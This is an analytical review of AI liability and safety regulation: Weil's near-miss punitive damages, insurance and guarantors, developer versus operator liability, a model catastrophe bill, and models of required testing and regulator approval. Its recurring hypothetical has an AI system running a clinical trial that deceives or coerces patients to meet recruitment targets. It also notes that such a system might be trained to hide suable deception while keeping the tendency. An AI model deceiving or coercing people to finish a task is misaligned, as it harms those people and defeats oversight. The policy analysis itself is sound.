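The proof assumes that a developer can always pay for the harm it causes, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from harms too large for a developer to pay for. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Weil understands that even for smaller disasters, current insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, enough for about a thousand deaths at $10 million each.

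Weil's answer is to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into taking part, and several become ill. The patients can sue for their injuries. But the developer released a system that would deceive people, and could not have known that the damage would stop there. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victims' losses, to cover the risk of a catastrophe.

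*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives Weil's formula for each victim's punitive award, S:

S = R × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

R is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for (Weil calls it N). CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected loss of everyone the developer could compensate. EP measures how closely the victim's type of injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk, and lower if they reduce the risk by less. EA is the average of this number across all the injuries.

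Suppose the clinical-trial system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. That is 100 expected deaths, so R is $1 billion. The developer also expected the system to cause $50 million of ordinary losses, half from deceiving patients and half from billing errors. Reducing deception would greatly reduce the catastrophic risk (EP = 0.9), but fixing the billing would reduce it only slightly (EP = 0.1), and the average EP is 0.5. A deceived patient with a $1 million injury bears 2% of the ordinary losses and receives $1 billion × 0.02 × (0.9 / 0.5), or $36 million, in punitive damages. A victim of a $1 million billing error receives $4 million. If losses match expectations, the developer pays $1 billion in punitive damages overall, which equals the expected catastrophic harm it would otherwise not have paid for.

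An added one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 more expected deaths, even if courts count only people already alive, and raises R by $80 billion. Few companies could pay that, so damages designed to get around the limit on what a firm can pay may still exceed it.

Courts would also have to estimate R. Weil suggests that expert evaluators list the possible routes to catastrophe and estimate the chance that the system could take each one and the chance that it would. Juries would then hear rival experts. Weil isn't very concerned about inconsistent juries, because a firm deciding whether to take a risk responds to the average award it expects. But this reasoning holds only if the firm can pay the awards. If juries were equally likely to award nothing or $2 billion, the average award would be $1 billion, but a firm with only $1 billion would expect to pay $500 million.

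American law would have to change as well. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. With legislation, developers would also know about the liability before the first accident.

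### Suppressed incidents

Near-miss damages could encourage a developer to prevent the incidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger in place. The developer of the clinical-trial system might train it to stop deceiving patients, who can sue, without removing its broader tendency to deceive. Weil acknowledges this problem in an exchange with readers of his summary and replies that the formula must give heavy weight to EP, so that large awards follow only the kinds of injury whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

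If the developer suppresses some ordinary injuries but not all of them, the formula still gives it the right incentives. Suppose it halves ordinary losses from $50 million to $25 million and leaves R at $1 billion. Punitive damages per dollar of injury then double, so the expected punitive total stays at $1 billion and the developer saves only $25 million. If it instead halved the catastrophic risk and left ordinary losses at $50 million, it would save $500 million.

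Complete suppression is different because a developer that prevents every injury has no plaintiffs and saves the whole $1.05 billion, even if the catastrophic risk is unchanged. Weil grants this exception. Because of it, eliminating the last few incidents could be worth far more to the developer than the harm they cause, and quiet settlements could be a cheap way to keep any that remain out of court.

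Rare incidents cause a related problem. Weil defines CT as expected losses but suggests estimating it from actual losses, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that anyone is hurt, with total losses of $50 million if it happens. The expected loss is $5 million. A court that used the actual $50 million for CT would award $1 billion in punitive damages, but the developer would have only a 10% chance of paying it, so its expected payment would be a tenth of what it should be. A court that used $5 million would award $10 billion. The expected payment would then be right, but the developer would need $10 billion to pay the award. If the chance of an incident were 1%, it would need $100 billion.

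Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if developers expected few near misses. It therefore seems most useful for faults that often show up in small ways, such as an agent deceiving people to finish its tasks. It offers much less protection against a system that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the first serious incident might be the catastrophe itself.

### Insurers and investors as guarantors

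Weil proposes compulsory insurance to deal with developers who expect few near misses or underrate the risk. Developers would have to carry more cover as their systems became more dangerous, and could not release a system until an insurer agreed to a policy they could afford. The premium would depend on the insurer's view of the risk, which matters when the developer is too optimistic.

In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion refused to buy a $50 million safeguard against a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. If it had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be $100 million without the safeguard and nothing with it, so buying the safeguard would save it $50 million overall. This requires an insurer that is willing to offer the cover and can tell whether the safeguard works. The developer would also again need prior permission, this time from an insurer, and avoiding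 that is one of liability's main attractions.

Nobody knows how much cover insurers could provide. Weil would start with a low estimate and let developers show that more is available. If a developer obtained a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would apply up to that amount and near-miss damages would cover the risk beyond it. The American nuclear industry has no equivalent of near-miss damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can receive money quickly, but the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do.

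Investors and business partners could also act as guarantors. *From Pigou to Extended Liability* (Tirole, 2010) analyses rules that make a firm's lender, parent company or partner pay when the firm cannot. In the same example, an investor liable for the $9 billion that the developer could not pay would expect to lose $90 million, and could refuse to fund the developer until it bought the $50 million safeguard. Tirole starts from what he calls the delegation principle, which holds that a guarantor should bear the full cost of the harm if it knows more about the firm than the government does. The guarantor can then write a contract that controls the firm's behaviour. If the guarantor knows no more than the government, extending liability to it achieves nothing that a compulsory fund could not.

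Tirole finds several reasons for charging firms less than the full harm they cause. If a firm and its guarantor may later renegotiate their contract, a partial charge can make it easier for the firm to raise money. A full charge may also drive out financially weaker firms. In general, the stronger a firm's finances and governance, the closer the charge should come to the full harm. This is awkward for AI because a young lab with little money may be able to do as much damage as a rich one.

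The guarantor may also run out of money. In Tirole's model of firms that monitor one another, the survivors should pay part of the cost of other firms' failures if those failures tend to happen when the survivors are doing well. They should pay nothing extra if the failures are unrelated to their own finances, and they should receive support if the failures are a sign of trouble for everyone. A serious AI accident could easily fit the last case. If it frightened customers away from the whole industry, a cloud-computing company that had invested in several labs would lose revenue just as the claims arrived.

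### Ordinary losses and extreme risks

The law can also make up for damages that courts cannot collect by charging manufacturers more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving vehicles, which cause ordinary accidents but may also carry a small risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for. The manufacturer decides how much the AI does without human control and how much to spend on safety research. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and benefit society, even if it also reduces safety research.

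The effectiveness of liability depends on the kind of research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the best levels of both autonomy and research if the research reduces the AI's risks in general. But if a firm can direct research specifically at the extreme risk, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation that limits the risk can do better. This is probably because a surcharge on ordinary crashes gives a manufacturer little reward for research that doesn't reduce the number of those crashes, such as research that prevents a hacker from taking over every vehicle at once.

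Weil's formula is meant to reward that sort of research, because the developer pays less when R falls, whatever happens to ordinary losses. But this works only if courts can measure how much the research reduced R, and for that they would need the same kind of evidence about catastrophic risks that a regulator would need to set a limit on them.

### Developer or operator

Full liability doesn't settle which company should pay when several are involved. One firm may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it to a lawyer who uses it to advise a client. Most American states apply joint and several liability. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole sum from any legally responsible party, and the responsible parties then divide it among themselves.

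*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares holding the developer liable with holding the operator liable. The operator is an expert who uses the AI's advice to choose between a safe course and a risky one, such as settling a case or taking it to trial. The advice may be a hallucination, and the expert can spend resources checking it, though checking catches only some errors.

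If Jack is liable, he checks the advice whenever the benefit to society justifies the effort, and he takes only sensible risks. But he can't see how much the developer has spent on accuracy, so he won't pay extra for it, and the developer spends nothing on it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but Jack has less reason to check.

Suppose an AI system advises a client whether to settle or go to trial. A trial has a 40% chance of costing the client $100,000, and the system is equally likely to recommend either option when it hallucinates. At 80% reliability, the expected harm from wrong recommendations to go to trial is 0.4 × 0.2 × ½ × $100,000 = $4,000. Raising reliability to 90% would save a liable developer $2,000. If a person checks the advice and catches 60% of the hallucinations, the same improvement saves the developer only $800. The developer then has less incentive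 to improve reliability, which is why De Chiara and colleagues find that better human checking can lead to a less accurate system.

Making the developer liable can even make Jack too cautious. If a mistake would badly damage his reputation, he may realise that he won't bother to check the AI's advice when the developer pays for errors. He then avoids both the AI and the risky course, although using the AI and checking its advice would have been better for everyone.

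The best rule may therefore change as the technology improves. Operator liability makes sense only if it leads operators to check the system's work and those checks matter. Once systems are accurate enough not to need checking, developers should pay. A compromise would be to hold the operator liable unless it checked the output, in which case the developer would pay. This rule would replace pure operator liability in many cases, but courts would need proof that the operator made the check.

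Developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to investing in prevention.

### A model bill for catastrophes

The case for operator liability depends on operators being able to check the system and wanting to avoid harm, so it is weak when the operator is a terrorist. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would make the developers of the most powerful models liable for catastrophes. It applies when an event, or a developer's combined harm over twelve months, involves at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

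Developers would be strictly and jointly liable, and could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own. A developer that published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to be careful before a release they cannot reverse.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), which accompanied the bill in July, argues that reasonable care cannot remove the danger and that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside the labs. It also says that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that cannot test or fix the underlying model. The bill would void contracts that require other companies to cover a developer's liability under the act. It would also exempt those companies from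 liability under the act, but not from liability under other law.

The bill comes close to what the full-liability result requires for a disaster costing a few billion dollars, which the largest developers could pay for. For much larger disasters, it adds little deterrence. It does not require insurance or charge for near misses, and it excludes passive investors and lenders, whom Tirole would sometimes make pay. Joint liability makes the assets of other developers in the chain available for compensation, but Weil estimates that this raises the largest harm anyone could compensate by less than a factor of ten. The institute's leading example is a model that helps someone develop a biological weapon and causes mass casualties. At $10 million a life, 10,000 deaths would cost $100 billion.

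## The case for requiring tests when developers cannot pay in full

Liability alone is not enough when a developer cannot pay for all the harm its system does. In a November 2023 paper, revised in January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed keeping liability and also requiring a test of every new system before wide release. After the test, the developer could release the system widely without a regulator's permission, which they consider an advantage.

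### A choice of how novel to be

The May 2026 model begins with a finished system. In the January 2024 version, the developer first chooses how far the system will depart from existing technology, which Guerreiro and colleagues call its novelty, ℓ. A homework tutor that marks multiple-choice quizzes would have low novelty, and one that designs its own lessons would have more. Novelty makes the system more useful, u(ℓ), though each further step adds less. It also raises the development cost, f(ℓ), and the expected harm, σ²(ℓ), both at an increasing rate.

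In this version, any test, however small, reveals the harm exactly. Total benefit and total harm both grow with the square of the number of users, so a trial on a ninth of the population does one eighty-first of the harm of a full release. A tiny trial does almost no harm, and the only significant drawback of testing is that everyone else has to wait.

If the whole population uses the system for one period, the gains are:

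Developer: [u(ℓ) − σ²(ℓ)] × N² − f(ℓ)

Society: [u(ℓ) − (N + 1) × σ²(ℓ)] × N² − f(ℓ)

If nobody can test or withdraw the system, the developer chooses more novelty than society wants, because harm grows with novelty and the developer counts only its own share of that harm. A legal limit on novelty would solve this problem. Guerreiro and colleagues compare such a limit to the European Commission's proposal to ban systems that pose unacceptable risks. When testing is possible, the limit is not enough, because the developer may still skip the test or ignore a bad result.

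Testing can also make more novelty desirable. In one numerical example, an unregulated developer chooses a novelty of 0.6 and releases at once. A planner who cannot run tests chooses only 0.16, but one who can run them chooses 10.7, because the planner can abandon the system if it turns out to be harmful. A developer required to test would also choose 10.7. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that required tests could lead to more novel products, at least when a test is sure to reveal the harm.

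### Why approval alone leaves novelty too high

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer who pays nothing for harm chooses too much novelty, even when a regulator controls both testing and release and permits wide release only if the benefit exceeds the harm. This is because the regulator checks only that the system is better than no system, and the developer may have been able to build a better one.

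Suppose that the developer in the worked example, which also has nine households, can build either of two tutors at the same cost. The plain tutor is worth 10 to each user and turns out to be harmless. The novel tutor is worth 12 and turns out to do 0.6 of harm to each of the ten parties, or 6 in all. The regulator would approve either. The plain tutor is better for society because it brings a net gain of 10 per user instead of 6. The developer would build the novel one, because it bears only 0.6 of the 6 in harm and so gains 11.4 instead of 10.

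Under liability, the developer of the novel tutor would owe the nine households 5.4 per user. This would reduce its gain to 6, so it would build the plain tutor instead. It could pay the 5.4 out of its revenue of 12. Liability can therefore influence a system's design even when the developer could not pay for a disaster.

The objection to approval does not apply if every system that passes the test is harmless, because the developer and society then gain the same amount from each approved system, and the developer has no reason to prefer a riskier design. But a regulator who approved only harmless systems would forbid many useful ones.

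### A ceiling equal to revenue

With full liability, the developer chooses the right novelty as well as the right release. Guerreiro and colleagues then suppose that the developer can pay no more in each period than it earns from sales in that period. In the worked example, this limit is 10 per user. If the harm is 5 to each party, the nine households lose 45 per user but receive only 10. Before a test, when the probability of harm is 0.4, the limit reduces the expected payment from 18 to 4 per user.

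| Decision | Developer without liability | Expected payment with ceiling | Developer with capped liability | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once, harm unknown | +8 | 4 | +4 | −10 |
| Release after good news | +10 | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Release after bad news | +5 | 10 | −5 | −40 |

The developer releases the system at once, although the expected loss to society is 10 per user. But if a test has revealed the bad case, the developer withdraws the system because it would lose 5 from release.

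The ceiling on what the developer can pay distorts its decision before the test because the developer averages over good and bad outcomes. It would keep all the revenue in the good case but pay for only part of the damage in the bad one. Once a test has revealed the bad case, the developer no longer has a possible good outcome to include in that average.

Guerreiro and colleagues prove this for any amount of harm. If households' losses are below the developer's revenue, the developer pays in full and makes the same choice as the planner. If their losses exceed its revenue, the developer loses everything it earned and still suffers its own share of the harm, so it withdraws. The planner would also withdraw, because the harm to households alone exceeds the benefit.

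Before a test, a ceiling weakens liability most when the harm is rare and very large. The next table uses the three earlier systems with equal average harm. Releasing any of them immediately costs society an expected 10 per user.

| Harm per user to each party | Expected payment without ceiling | Expected payment with ceiling | Developer's result from immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 18 | 10 | −2 |
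| 5 with probability 0.4 | 18 | 4 | +4 |
| 10,000 with probability 1 in 5,000 | 18 | 0.002 | +7.998 |

Capped liability stops the developer from releasing the first system but has almost no effect on the release of the third system, which could cause a catastrophe.

### What the required test adds

Suppose the two periods count equally and a trial on one household would reveal the truth. A developer with capped liability would rather release the system to all nine households at once, because it would learn just as much and earn more in the meantime, and would still withdraw the system after a bad result. Its expected gain would be 45, against 29 if it ran the trial first. Society would have an expected loss of 18 from the immediate release and an expected gain of 22 from the trial. A law requiring the trial would therefore lower the developer's expected gain by 16 and make society better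 off by 40 in expectation.

The testing requirement also corrects the developer's choice of how novel a system to build. After the test, the developer either releases the system and pays for all the harm it causes, or withdraws it and earns nothing. Either way, the developer's gain equals society's, so it prefers the same designs as the planner.

Guerreiro and colleagues compare no liability, capped liability and unlimited liability, each with and without a required test. In all six cases, the developer chooses how novel its system is and makes the final decision on release. Without liability, it gets both wrong, even if the law requires a test. With unlimited liability, it gets everything right without a test requirement. Adding a requirement then changes nothing for risky systems and needlessly delays those safe enough to release immediately.

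Under capped liability alone, developers make the right final decision but choose the wrong level of novelty and test too little. Adding a required test leads them to get all three right whenever society would want a test. The remaining mistake is that the requirement delays safe systems.

Requiring a test only where a planner would run one would not remove the mistake entirely, because a developer with capped liability would still choose the wrong level of novelty for the systems it could release untested.

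A country could combine liability with required testing on its own if the harm stayed within its borders, but harm that crossed borders would generally require cooperation with other countries.

### Developers that bear none of the harm

In the worked example, the developer withdraws a harmful system only because the developer itself would suffer 5 of harm. If it suffered none (χ = 0), releasing the system would bring in 10 in revenue and cost 10 in damages, so the developer would be indifferent between releasing and withdrawing it.

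This happens in the part of the January 2024 paper on harm to users, where the developer escapes the harm because it does not use its own product. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the developer is indifferent in the bad case, but in their formal result it agrees with the regulator to withdraw. In the May 2026 version, they state the missing assumption that an indifferent developer does what the planner wants.

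Restoring the developer's share of the harm would make little difference in a large country. If a user still did 45 of harm in total, but spread over a million households instead of nine, a developer that suffered as much as one household would lose 0.000045 per user. If the units were dollars, the developer's payoffs from withdrawal and release would differ by less than a hundredth of a cent per user.

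Very small advantages, such as keeping customers or collecting their data, could then lead a developer to keep a harmful system on the market. The developer might also have paid part of the revenue to its shareholders before the victims sued, so that the courts could recover only 90% of what it had earned. But a modest fine for releasing a system after a bad test would be enough to make the developer withdraw it instead.

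A liability cap set by lawmakers could do more damage. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes capping developers' liability for AI catastrophes, partly to make the risk insurable. It answers the worry that a cap would encourage recklessness by noting that liability is already limited in practice to what the responsible party can pay. That answer is sound only if the cap is at least as high as what the developer can pay. In the worked example, with a cap of 4 per user, the developer would gain 1 from releasing a system it knew to be harmful, even after subtracting its own harm of 5.

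### Tests that leave some doubt

A more serious weakness is the assumption that a test reveals the harm exactly. Suppose that, after the test, there is still a probability q that the system does 5 of harm to each party. With the ceiling of 10, the gains per user from releasing it are:

Developer: 10 − 5q − 10q = 10 − 15q

Society: 10 − 50q

The developer releases the system if q is at most 2/3, but release benefits society only if q is at most 0.2. At q = 0.5, the developer gains 2.5 per user and society loses 15. Because a good outcome is still possible, the cap on damages distorts the developer's decision just as it did before the test. The May 2026 version of the paper confirms that capped damages fail in both periods when tests leave some uncertainty.

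An imperfect test can still lead the developer to make the choice society would want. Suppose that dangerous systems fail the test 80% of the time and harmless ones fail it 20% of the time. If the probability of harm is 40% before the test, it rises to 73% after a failure and falls to 14% after a pass. The developer then withdraws the system if it fails and releases it if it passes.

Suppose instead that harmless systems fail 30% of the time. A failure is then weaker evidence of danger, and raises the probability only to 64%. The developer still releases the system, for an expected gain of 0.4 per user, although the expected loss to society is 22. With this slightly higher rate of false alarms, requiring the test no longer changes the release decision.

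Guerreiro and colleagues concede that measuring these harms would be hard and would require regulators to invest heavily in expertise and computing. Their January 2024 proposal depends on good measurements both when the developer decides whether to release its AI and when courts set damages.

### The cost of testing everything

Guerreiro and colleagues argue that requiring tests for every system would be nearly optimal in practice, because the test would take only a small fraction of the time the system is in use. In the model, that fraction is the weight on the first period, 1 − β. If it is close to zero, delaying a safe system gives up almost none of its benefits.

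But the leading AI models are soon replaced and retired. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of the company's active and retired models, includes Claude Sonnet 4, with a version date of May 14, 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated four and a half months later, on September 29. Sonnet 4.6 followed after a similar interval, in February 2026. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet exactly a year after its version date. A three-month test would have taken up a quarter of that year, or about two-thirds of the time between one Sonnet model and the next.

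The worked example shows roughly how much society loses by requiring a test. If the probability of harm is 0.1, immediate release is worth 5 per user to society in the first period. People learn the truth during that period whether or not the release is wide, and the system is then worth an expected 9 in the second. With a very small required test, society loses the 5. That is about 5% of the system's value if the test takes one month of a twelve-month life, but more than half if it takes three months of a four-and-a-half-month life.

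These percentages apply only to the new model's improvement over the old one, which customers can keep using while they wait. If every new model had to be tested for three months, people would always be using models about three months behind the latest. The loss from this delay is small for minor updates and larger for major advances. It arises only for systems that society would be willing to release untested, because society would want to wait for riskier ones anyway.

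A shorter test would reduce the delay but leave more doubt about the harm, and capped liability works badly when doubt remains. A month might be long enough to find out whether a chatbot helps fraudsters, but it would be much too short to find out whether a homework tutor leaves pupils worse at mathematics. The "small fraction" argument is therefore most convincing for products that stay in use for years and do their harm quickly, which describes few of the most advanced models.

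### Liability and regulation as complements

Economists gave reasons for combining liability with safety rules long before the AI debate. The closest forerunner of the January 2024 proposal is Shavell's 1984 model of using the two together, in which a regulator who cannot tell how dangerous each firm is sets one standard for all of them. The less dangerous firms just meet the standard, while the threat of liability leads the more dangerous ones to exceed it.

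Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion, but their argument, unlike Shavell's, does not rely on firms that escape suit or cannot pay. The article circulated as a working paper in December 1987 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in September 1990, although Guerreiro and colleagues date it to 1983.

Their argument concerns negligence rules, under which a firm chooses how much to spend on precautions without knowing how much care a court will later demand. Extra spending reduces the harm for which the firm may have to pay and raises the chance that a court will find it careful enough to owe nothing. Uncertainty about the legal standard affects both benefits, so the firm may spend too much or too little.

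For example, suppose the best level of precaution costs $500,000, which leaves $200,000 of expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of precaution reduces expected harm by one dollar. The firm thinks the court's standard is equally likely to be anywhere between $350,000 and $650,000. If it spends $500,000, it has a 50% chance of being liable, so another dollar saves it 50 cents in expected damages. The extra dollar also lowers its chance of being liable by 1 in 300,000, which saves a further 67 cents. The total saving of $1.17 exceeds the cost, so the firm spends more than it should.

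If the standard might instead be anywhere between $100,000 and $900,000, the extra dollar lowers the chance of liability by only 1 in 800,000, which is worth 25 cents. The total saving is 75 cents, less than the dollar spent, so the firm spends too little.

A minimum safety standard corrects the second case. If the law requires at least $300,000 of precaution and the firm concludes that no court will demand less, the range of possible standards narrows to $300,000 to $900,000. An extra dollar of precaution then saves the firm exactly one dollar when it is spending $500,000, so it chooses that level, which is the best one. The right legal minimum is well below the best level because liability provides the rest of the incentive. In the first case, the firm already spends too much, so any minimum that affected its expectations would make matters worse.

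In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in its proofs. The calculation uses the average harm of all accidents, but a firm pays only when a court finds it liable, and those accidents may be worse than average. The results hold if damages equal the harm expected beforehand and the chance of an accident does not depend on the circumstances that shape the court's view. Ewerhart and Schmitz call these assumptions mild, but they seem less mild for AI, because a disaster could itself persuade a court that the developer should have been more careful.

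*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives a further reason to combine liability with safety rules. When money cannot fully compensate a victim, as with death or serious injury, a negligence rule alone can be inefficient, and the best policy may add a safety rule. This applies to AI systems that can kill people, however rich their developers are.

Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with a very uncertain legal standard of care, and car accidents as an example of a familiar risk. Advanced AI is much closer to genetic engineering. Their argument therefore supports requiring tests under a negligence rule, even for a developer that could pay every claim. It also suggests that the required test can be less demanding than the ideal one, as long as passing it does not protect the developer from lawsuits.

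## The case for staged testing with a regulator's approval

Capped liability gives a developer poor incentives whenever a test leaves doubt about the harm. Removing the cap would help only if the developer judged the odds of harm as society does. In March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues proposed that a regulator decide how many people may use a risky system at first and, after a test, whether to allow wide release, and they kept this proposal in May 2026. Their main reason is that developers may be more optimistic than everyone else, which would be a problem even if developers could pay for any harm.

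### Optimistic developers under full liability

In an earlier example, a developer put the probability of harm at 0.1 and society put it at 0.4, so under full liability the developer expected to gain 5 per user and society expected to lose 10. Guerreiro and colleagues show that the gap between the two is always

(N + χ) × (society's expected harm − the developer's expected harm).

In the example this is 10 × (2 − 0.5) = 15 per user.

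Higher damages could offset the optimism, but courts would have to award about 4.3 times the actual harm to make this developer expect the same loss as society. That multiple would lead a developer with accurate beliefs to withhold useful systems, and no multiple would deter a developer that was certain its system was safe. In September 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues suggested adding a surcharge to the damages, but their formula corrects only for the harm the developer expects to suffer itself, not for the much larger error in the damages it expects to pay.

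A test that revealed the harm exactly would end the disagreement, and under full liability the optimist would withdraw a harmful system. A less reliable test may not change the optimist's decision. Suppose harmful systems fail the test 80% of the time and harmless ones fail it 40% of the time. After a failure, society's estimate of the probability of harm rises from 40% to 57%, but the optimist's rises only from 10% to 18%. The optimist still releases the system, expecting to gain 0.9 per user after paying all damages, while society expects to lose 18.6 per user.

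### Two decisions for the regulator

Under the proposal, the regulator makes the planner's choice at each stage, using its own estimate of the harm. Before any test, it allows wide release if the expected harm is no higher than the planner's threshold, u/(N + χ). Otherwise, it limits the number of users to the test size the planner would choose. After the test, it applies the same threshold to its updated estimate and either permits wide release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

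The regulator doesn't need to find out what the developer believes. A limit on users works regardless, because every developer wants at least as many users as the planner does. In the worked example, a developer that faced no liability would gain 5 from each tester even if it were certain the system was harmful, so it would fill every place in the test.

The regulator also doesn't need to commit to the rule in advance. At each stage, it would want to do what the rule requires anyway, so developers have no reason to expect it to back down.

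A required test also produces evidence that a developer worried about lawsuits might prefer not to have. Because of this problem, Ramakrishnan calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" and wants a government body or neutral experts to ensure that developers investigate their systems' risks. This argument supports required testing more directly than it supports a regulator's veto over release.

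### The size of the test

The best size for the test depends on how quickly people learn from it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test on μ households produces information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the smallest number of households certain to produce information and α is between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, even a tiny test is very likely to produce information.

The planner adds testers until the expected harm from one more equals the value of the extra chance of learning. This gives a test of

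μ = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ if the formula gives a larger number, because testers beyond κ would add harm and no information. Λ (lambda) is the information benefit-cost ratio, which is 0.6 in the worked example when the two periods count equally.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a test on half the population, or 4.5 of the nine households, would be certain to produce information. The formula gives a test size of 4.5 × 0.6² = 1.62 households, or 18% of the population. The test has an expected social cost of 8.1 and an expected benefit of 16.2, for a net gain of 8.1.

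A test of this size has only a 60% chance of producing information. If it produces none, the regulator doesn't change its estimate and withholds the system, even though the system has a 60% chance of being harmless. A real regulator could run another test, but the model has only two periods.

Slower learning makes the best test smaller. If a test had to include all nine households to be certain of producing information, the planner would test on 9% of the population and have a 30% chance of learning anything. Each tester would do as much harm as before but add less to the chance of learning, so fewer testers would be worth including.

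### Taxes when developers hide their beliefs

A regulator could instead charge developers before release for the harm the regulator expects, regardless of what the developers expect. This largely solves the problem of developers' optimism after the test. If the regulator thinks the system is harmful, it can set a tax equal to the whole price, and the developer will withdraw.

If taxes corrected only for the harm in each period, an optimist would run too large a test. It values a test more than society does because it thinks good news is more likely. In the worked example, full information is worth 6 per user to society, but the optimist expects it to be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under those taxes, it would test on about 40% of the population instead of 18%.

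Guerreiro and colleagues derive a further tax that removes this excess, but the amount owed depends on what the developer believes. For a test on 18% of the population, an optimistic developer that reports its beliefs honestly would owe about 48, while one that shared society's beliefs would owe about 29. The optimist can therefore save nearly 40% by pretending to share society's beliefs. If the regulator believed this and charged the lower rates, the optimist would test on half the population.

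A regulator that cannot tell developers apart can set only a single tax rate, which will be too low for some and too high for others. Suppose half of developers share society's beliefs and half are optimists. In the worked example, the best single rate is about 22 per tester, which leads the first group to test on about 9% of the population and the optimists on about 24%. Society's average net gain is 7.6, compared with 8.1 when the regulator sets the test size directly. If hidden beliefs are the only problem, approval therefore does only about 6% better than the best tax.

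The advantage is much larger when developers cannot pay the full tax. A tax of 22 is more than twice the developer's revenue of 10 per user. If the tax could not exceed that revenue, both kinds of developer would test on half the population, and society's net gain would fall to 4.5. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that limited liability generally makes tests too large under taxes of this kind, even when everyone agrees about the harm.

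They also show that a more elaborate tax could match the results of approval. It would take all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong number of users and charge other developers nothing, so it would in effect be a limit on user numbers enforced through the tax system.

### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Economists usually compare taxes with limits using the framework in Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*, in which firms know their own costs and the regulator does not. Suppose a regulator sets a pollution tax that is 10 too low. A factory emits ten tons too many if each further ton costs 1 more to clean up than the ton before, but only two tons too many if each costs 5 more. Limits are better when firms' costs rise slowly compared with the benefits of control, because a small error in the tax would then cause a large error in quantity.

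Guerreiro and colleagues point out that taxes fail in their model for a different reason, which is that the regulator can only guess at developers' beliefs. In Weitzman's model, setting a limit wastes what only the firm knows about its costs, even though the best quantity depends on those costs. In the AI model, a limit wastes no knowledge, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the planner's beliefs, so the best number of users doesn't depend on the developer's. A limit would waste knowledge if the developer were optimistic because it had seen evidence that the regulator had not.

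### Why the recommendation changed

In January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended combining liability with required tests and leaving the final decision to the developer. In an intermediate version from September 2024, they considered developers that disagree with society and concluded that neither kind of tax was workable. They turned instead to tests and approval by a regulator, but called this only second-best, because developers would still choose how novel to make their systems and would generally make them too novel.

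In the model, the regulator could reach the social optimum if it could commit to rejecting every system except one with the ideal level of novelty. But it would not want to carry out that threat. In the earlier example, the plain tutor brings society 10 per user and the novel tutor brings 6. If the developer builds the novel one anyway, the regulator must choose between a gain of 6 and nothing, so it approves. The developer can foresee this, so the threat has no effect. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent. An agency that dealt with the same developers for years might reject the novel tutor to protect its reputation, but the model contains only one product.

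In the March 2025 version, Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer already "has designed an algorithm" and that the regulator cannot affect the design. This removes the problem of novelty, and approval then achieves the social optimum. The conclusion is stronger because the model leaves out the choice of what to build, which developers still make in practice.

Approval and liability could therefore be useful together. Approval would prevent an optimist from releasing a system that society considered too dangerous, while liability would give the developer a reason to prefer the plain tutor. The May 2026 version compares the two policies as alternatives and does not examine the combination.

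### A limit that moves with the evidence

A developer often knows more about its system than a regulator does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that works well whatever the developer knows. In their model, a firm develops or deploys a technology in steps that it cannot undo. More of the technology is better if it is safe and worse if it is dangerous. The firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs, but the firm learns at least as much as the regulator as it proceeds. The firm is also more willing to take risks, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm.

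The recommended rule is an adaptive sandbox. The firm pays no extra tax for going further, up to a limit it may not exceed. The regulator raises the limit when its own evidence is encouraging and lowers it when the evidence is bad. The limit is always where the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself with only the information it has.

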